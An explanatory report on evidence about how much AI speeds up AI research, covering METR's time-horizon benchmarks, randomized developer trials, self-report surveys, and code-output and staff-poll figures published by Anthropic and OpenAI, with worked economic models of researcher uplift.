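# Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

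## What counts as a speed-up, and what benchmarks of AI agents show

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use their AI models to help build the next ones. Researchers repeatedly come up with an idea (such as a new training method or a better mix of data), write the code to try it, run experiments, and judge from the results whether the idea deserves a bigger test. The experiments need compute, meaning time on large banks of specialized chips, and a lab rarely has enough to try everything. AI helps most visibly with the code. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help, can take over whole pieces of a project.

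How much AI speeds up a lab's research is in dispute. Because better models help build better models, a large enough speed-up could keep progress accelerating without more compute, while a small one would add only a little to a trend driven mostly by chips and money. How large it would have to be depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much further software improves for each increase in research work.

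### Four meanings of "speed-up"

Some of the disagreement comes from people using one word for four quantities.

Task speed-up is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of it on coding and half on everything else (reading, planning, discussing results), and AI makes the coding 10 times faster, a task speed-up of 10. The same week's work now takes 22 hours (20 + 2), so the researcher finishes it only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the week's work would go only twice as fast, because the other 20 hours would remain.

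In practice, people change their mix of tasks, doing more coding because AI has made it faster. Value uplift accounts for this by measuring how much more valuable a person's total output is with AI, including the effect of changes in which tasks they choose. Say the researcher now spends 8 hours a week on code and 32 on the rest. Without AI, the same work would have taken 80 hours of code plus 32 of the rest, or 112 hours, which is 2.8 times the old week. A researcher estimating how long this week's work would have taken by hand would therefore correctly answer "2.8 times as long". But the week is probably not 2.8 times as valuable, because a researcher given 112 hours without AI would hardly have spent 80 of them on code. If doubling all output doubles its value, the value uplift is between 1.8 and 2.8. For a single task, the gap between speed-up and value uplift can be much wider. Building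 a plotting tool in one hour with AI instead of 30 is a task speed-up of 30, but the gain is small if the researcher would never have spent more than two hours on it.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, as if the researcher worked that many times faster. Tidier code and nicer dashboards have some value but add little to uplift. Running ten agents on ten side projects also doesn't produce the main project's result ten times sooner.

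The pace of progress is how fast a lab's models improve, and it depends on compute as well as on people. If a project needs five weeks of researchers' work and five weeks of waiting for experiments, a researcher uplift of 2 halves the researchers' five weeks. The project then takes 7.5 weeks instead of 10, so the pace rises by a third. To make the pace 1.7 times faster, the project would have to take 5.9 weeks. Researchers would have 0.9 weeks to do what used to take them five, which requires an uplift of nearly 6. A real lab is less rigid than this, since faster researchers can also design smaller experiments or pick better ones. But the example shows why *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, treats a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress as much more significant than employees who are 1.7 times more productive.

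### RE-Bench

One can ask whether AI can do parts of researchers' work at all before asking how much it helps them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test this. An influential one is RE-Bench (for research engineering), published in November 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues built it from seven machine-learning tasks. One is to speed up a low-level program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to shorten a training run while keeping the same end result, and a third is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger one.

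Each task comes with a poor starting solution, which scores 0 on METR's scale. A strong reference solution scores 1, and better solutions can score higher. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in the same computing environments as the agents. The time budgets in the results are totals, so an agent with eight hours could make one long attempt, or make many short ones and keep the best.

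Given a total of two hours, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. At eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead. At 32 hours, the humans scored about twice as high as the top agent, with their score taken from the best of several eight-hour attempts. A person needs most of two hours just to understand an unfamiliar problem, so much of the agents' early lead came from their speed in writing and testing code. They lacked the ability to keep improving a solution over a long period.

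Those results are out of date. In METR's November 20, 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A score of 0.6 on RE-Bench is hard to compare with a score on any other benchmark, and models quickly approach the maximum score on benchmarks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human time as a common unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

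METR began with 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 from a broader set of software problems, and 66 very short ones. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. METR estimated the time for tasks that had no usable human time.

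Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. The researchers turned every run into a pass or a fail; on RE-Bench, a pass meant reaching the average score of humans who had worked for seven to nine hours. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity of interest, $h$, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, because the bracket is zero when $t = h$ and $\sigma(0)$ is one half.

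With $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms, an agent succeeds on a third of tasks that are twice as long as its horizon, and on four fifths of tasks that are a quarter as long as its horizon. Real agents come close to this, as Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon therefore succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

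METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labor it can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish much sooner than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

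### From one hour to 27

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time over those six years at 207 days, or about seven months, with signs of faster growth since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of recent models on a larger suite of 228 tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues, using newer and harder tasks, now report horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

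That is a doubling time of roughly 110 days, far shorter than the seven months of the old trend. METR's figures don't show growth speeding up further during 2026, though the tasks have changed each time, so this comparison needs caution. The end points give a similar rate. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, to explain why. METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and the model passed most of the available tasks, which left too few failures to fit the curve precisely. The human timings were also weakest for the long tasks. In the January suite, METR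 had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
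| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of 2026, but after the Opus 4.6 result thought this much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is close to the original forecast, which is a fair reason not to rely on any single measurement. In May, METR had warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November suite was its attempt to measure longer horizons reliably.

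*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside statistical analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. The trend itself could be wrong if METR happened to use stronger people on the harder tasks, and this possibility has not been ruled out.

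Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise the separate question of whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps for an AI. They estimated from the data how difficulty for the models varies with human time, and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve. Growth since then has been over a range where difficulty rises faster, which if anything makes it more impressive.

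### Why neither measure is a speed-up

An agent on RE-Bench or on METR's longer tasks works alone, with complete instructions at the start and a score at the end. A researcher who uses an agent has to write the instructions and check its output, and the benchmarks don't measure that work.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task would take a capable outsider 10 hours, and an agent succeeds at it half the time. Writing instructions takes an hour, checking the result takes another, and if the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The outsider's expected time with the agent is 2 + 5 = 7 hours, a task speed-up of about 1.4. Someone who knows the code and needs only two hours for the task would take an expected 2 + 1 = 3 hours with the agent, an hour longer than working alone.

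METR's human times come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the contractor-to-staff ratio carries over to longer tasks, a 27-hour horizon might correspond to roughly 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. This difference in speed also makes it less surprising that experienced developers in a 2025 randomized trial took longer with AI than without it.

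The benchmark can also understate how useful an agent is. In practice, a person can correct an agent that goes wrong ten minutes in, which the benchmark doesn't allow, or start twenty runs overnight and keep the best. When a computer can check the answer, an agent that succeeds half the time is nearly as useful as one that always succeeds.

Much of the work in a lab is messier than these tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" (no clear feedback, changing conditions, scarce resources) and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. METR has since found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from benchmark scores with horizons for real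 work inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from a general capabilities index instead of using METR's measurements, and part of the gap may again come from comparing tasks timed on outsiders with tasks timed on insiders. Even so, the gap is too large for the benchmark horizon to be read as the length of job a lab can hand over to AI.

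Choosing what to work on is even further from what these tests cover. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best where a computer can check success immediately, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. METR's November suite included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much less well on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When asked to design new tests of AI ability, the models produced none that METR's staff found useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.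 But these ratings are the judgments of a few expert readers, with no human completion times to plot them against. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

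## Randomized trials of developers working with and without AI

Benchmarks leave out the time people spend instructing an agent and checking its work. A randomized trial includes that time, because it compares how long people take to finish real work with and without AI. The trial has to assign AI to tasks at random, because developers who chose for themselves would use AI where they expected it to help, and those tasks might have gone quickly anyway.

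Before 2025, most experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. In one, developers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 56% faster than developers without one. But little real software work looks like that exercise, and models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Other studies measured real work by counting lines of code or proposed changes, but those counts can rise without more getting done, for example if AI writes wordier code.

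### METR's 2025 trial

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old on average, with more than a million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

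Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything longer than about two hours into smaller tasks. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing more code.

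On tasks with AI allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could use a search engine but no generative AI. When they finished, they submitted the code to their project as they normally would, usually for another developer to review, and made any changes the reviewer asked for. They reported how long they had worked before the review and how long after it. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they had followed the rules.

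The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect with a regression, which in simplified form is:

$$\log T = a + b\cdot A + c\cdot\log F + \text{error}$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including $F$ accounts for some tasks being bigger than others. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^b - 1$. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly longer, so average times were 34% higher with AI but only 19% higher after adjusting for the forecasts.

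Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, a task speed-up of 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

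The developers' forecasts correlated reasonably well with how long tasks actually took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time needed.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

The developers were free to ignore AI, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. METR therefore lists their over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown.

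The developers also knew their code extremely well, which contributed to the slowdown. AI seemed to slow them down most on the kinds of task they had the most experience with. The size and complexity of the projects contributed too, and some developers reported that the AI edited code unrelated to the task.

Developers also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older programs depended on it. The AI didn't have this knowledge, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings METR analyzed, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

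METR looked at 15 other possible explanations. It found evidence against six, including cheating, outdated models and the choice of statistical method, but couldn't settle the other nine. For example, developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, though this difference could be chance. They also chose the order of their tasks, and might have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, although none reported doing so. AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

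One participant's account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, suggests that developers may also lose time to social media. This developer would open it while a prompt was running, then stay for much longer than the prompt took. The developer adds that this happened much less during the study, so it may be more relevant to ordinary work with AI than to the 19% slowdown. METR's estimate for this developer ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up, so one developer's tasks can reveal little.

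### Objections to the result

Sixteen developers is a small sample. METR found that the slowdown persisted when it measured time differently or used other statistical methods, but those checks all use the same 16 people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, estimates how much the result might change if the trial were repeated with other developers and projects. No comparable trials exist, so the reanalysis assumes that results would vary between trials about as much as they typically do in medicine and economics. It finds only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average across all such trials. The estimate for METR's own participants barely changes. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about these developers in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about developers in general.

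Another objection is that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training, and found a similar slowdown among those who already knew Cursor. It also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons split a small sample, so they can't rule out that someone with hundreds of hours of practice would have worked faster with AI.

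Critics also point out that long-time maintainers of mature projects are about the hardest people for AI to help. METR agrees, and says its results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. It doesn't claim that AI slowed down most developers, or that later models would slow down the ones it studied. AI research at a company involves both a main codebase that researchers know well and many short programs written for a single experiment, where documentation and tidy style matter less.

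### How a capable agent can still cost time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour, so it should have been able to do many of the trial's tasks by itself. To investigate why that didn't save time, METR tested an agent running this model on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

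The agent's code passed the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time, roughly as expected from a one-hour horizon. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions in full, including four that had passed. None could be merged into the project without further work. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation and formatting.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, and 42 minutes to fix a typical one. The same tasks took about 78 minutes by hand. That leaves 36 minutes for writing instructions, waiting, reading the agent's code and retrying failed attempts. If those take longer, the developer would have finished sooner without the agent. One participant in the trial spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand. The repair times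 are rough guesses by METR staff, who don't maintain these projects, so the true margin could be larger or smaller than 36 minutes.

Newer agents have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to METR's research notes for March 2026, maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. METR (2026) cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the faults.

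### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. By then, many developers had moved to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can do more of a task without help. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. The trial included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first study. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

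| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Follow-up, returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Follow-up, new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time. The signs are easy to misread, partly because METR's post refers to "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

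Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It also thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, mainly because of a selection effect.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

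This lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, AI speeds up only one of the remaining seven, and the measured saving is about 7%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without it, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also often did something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task. A developer who counts the whole wait as work will overstate how much of their day the task took.

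METR (2026) notes that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the developers most likely to be missing are the heaviest users of AI, and they may resemble AI company staff more than the average participant does.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how large the error might be. TFD found a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. This is a rough guess, because nobody has data on the missing tasks.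 The 2-hour task that would have taken 20 hours by hand suggests that AI could have saved far more time on them than on anything in the sample.

### Other ways to run the experiment

METR's post proposes several alternatives. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while. METR could also assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Developers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise because developers differ so much. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing their tasks but make the work less realistic.

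METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that got around developers' refusal to work without AI by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning the model. Participants all had the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster in eight hours of active work. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

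This is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in an open-source project. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. Speeding up a script also has a clear score, which suits AI well.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an observational study of ordinary work, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose by less. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back. METR's trials largely miss this extra review work because they count the time of the developer who writes the code but not the reviewer's.

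METR (2026) tried another approach, using 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because the model's estimates were probably too high and some of the work was tasks nobody would have done without AI.

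The person with the largest gain ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Both of METR's trials timed tasks one by one, so they may miss much of the benefit for people who run several agents at once.

### What people report about their own gains

Surveys are cheaper than any of these methods and don't require participants to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median reported speed-up on tasks was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value uplift produced medians between 1.4x and 2x.

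On one of those value questions, the median respondent also estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 trial took place around the first of those dates. Its developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which amounts to working 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually slowed down. People would therefore probably give an answer of about 1.3 for that period whether or not AI was helping them.

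The trial's developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 minutes divided by 80). If the people in the survey made the same error, their median reported speed-up of 3 would be an actual speed-up of 2. But the error was measured in one small trial of people working on code they knew very well, and nobody knows whether it has stayed the same. The tools are much better now, and it is harder to wrongly believe you saved several hours than a few minutes. The error is a good reason to doubt that a small reported gain is real, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people who report a threefold speed-up have gained anything.

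The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who had reported a value uplift of 10 or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

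Earlier staff surveys at AI companies, such as Anthropic's, focused on speed. METR recommends that the companies ask about value instead. It also suggests asking managers how much more their teams produce with AI, since managers may judge this more accurately than people judge their own work.

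## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can count every line of code their staff merge and every hour an agent runs, and no outside trial can match those records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of them since June 2026. Most of the figures measure activity, such as how much code people merged, which can grow many times over while results grow much less. A few measure results, such as whether an agent finished its task or how fast a program ran afterwards.

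### Anthropic's code counts

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it counts only lines it can trace to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and some of the other lines come from automatic tools rather than people.

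The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster anyone works. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and Claude adds 400 unneeded lines, Claude's share is 80%, but the engineer is no faster.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees.

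Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Claude sped up this task enormously, but the increase in value was much smaller because nobody would otherwise have done the work.

OpenAI's public Codex repository shows a milder version of the same trend. The research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced changes that the models estimated would take such an engineer more than 24 hours.

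### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what eight times as much code would imply about researcher uplift, if a line of code were still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor $U = M^{\beta}$, the researcher uplift. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, the uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.83.

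This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a fixed, middling degree. In reality, extra code might be nearly useless to a researcher with no time to think about the results. Or it might replace a lot of thinking, if running a hundred variants is as good as working out which one should succeed. Kwa therefore also used a more general formula, in which a number $\sigma$ sets how easily one kind of work substitutes for the other:

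$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

The new quantity $g$ is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published $g$, but for any $\sigma$, the two equations give the $g$ and $U$ that fit an eightfold rise in code.

| Substitution ($\sigma$) | Coding speed-up per hour ($g$) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift ($U$) |
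|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster move their time to other work, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same amount of code.

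The effects cancel this closely only because code output rose about eightfold. Near $\sigma = 1$, the influence of $\sigma$ is proportional to $(\ln M)^2/2 - \ln M$, which is zero when $M$ is about 7.4. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 8.5 for $\sigma = 2$. The method will therefore become less informative if code output keeps growing.

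The assumption that coding was half the work matters much more. Kwa chose it as roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if coding was a third of the work and 4.3 if it was 70%.

The uplift could also be below 2 because AI may write wordier code, making each new line worth less than an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa combined this with a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, even though AI was already writing most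 of the code at the start of that period.

Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a whole statistical analysis redone for one sanity check. The formulas allow for some of this, since they assume that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. But they also assume that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If people code more because it has become fun, they produce more code without producing more research.

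Kwa thinks all three problems are real but probably not large enough, and puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. Any help from AI with reading, planning or analysis would add to that. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### The staff poll and its critics

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, as with no AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude things like the four-year clean-up. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower", partly because METR has found that developers overestimate their own gains. The company still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do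 their core work several times faster.

Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Ryan Greenblatt criticized how the figure was reported in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, mainly because Anthropic didn't explain in the card what people had been asked. "Four times" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that researcher uplift was 4. Greenblatt considers the second reading very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55.

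Anthropic has since described the question, which answers part of the complaint. But Greenblatt's guess and Kwa's estimate still differ, and the few months between them don't explain the gap. Code output in the first quarter of 2026 was already 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 in Kwa's simple formula. Greenblatt and Kwa probably disagree about how much the extra code is worth, and neither has the internal data to settle it.

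METR reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence. Respondents to the March poll gave a number, which is less coarse, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

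Anthropic says that in April AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because the pace also depends on compute. In Greenblatt's rough model, the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 if compute for experiments stays fixed. About two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithmic research and the rest from bigger training runs. Progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast with an uplift of 2.83, and 1.75 times as fast with an uplift of 4.

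Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree more about how far away a doubling is. According to the system card, a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift that Anthropic observes, or about 40x if the poll is right. In Greenblatt's model, it takes 5.3x. That result is sensitive to the model's exponent, and the other values Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, 0.3 and 0.7, give about 21x and 3.7x. All three results are well below 40x, so Anthropic may be closer to a doubling than its system card suggests.

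### Tests that measure results

As a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

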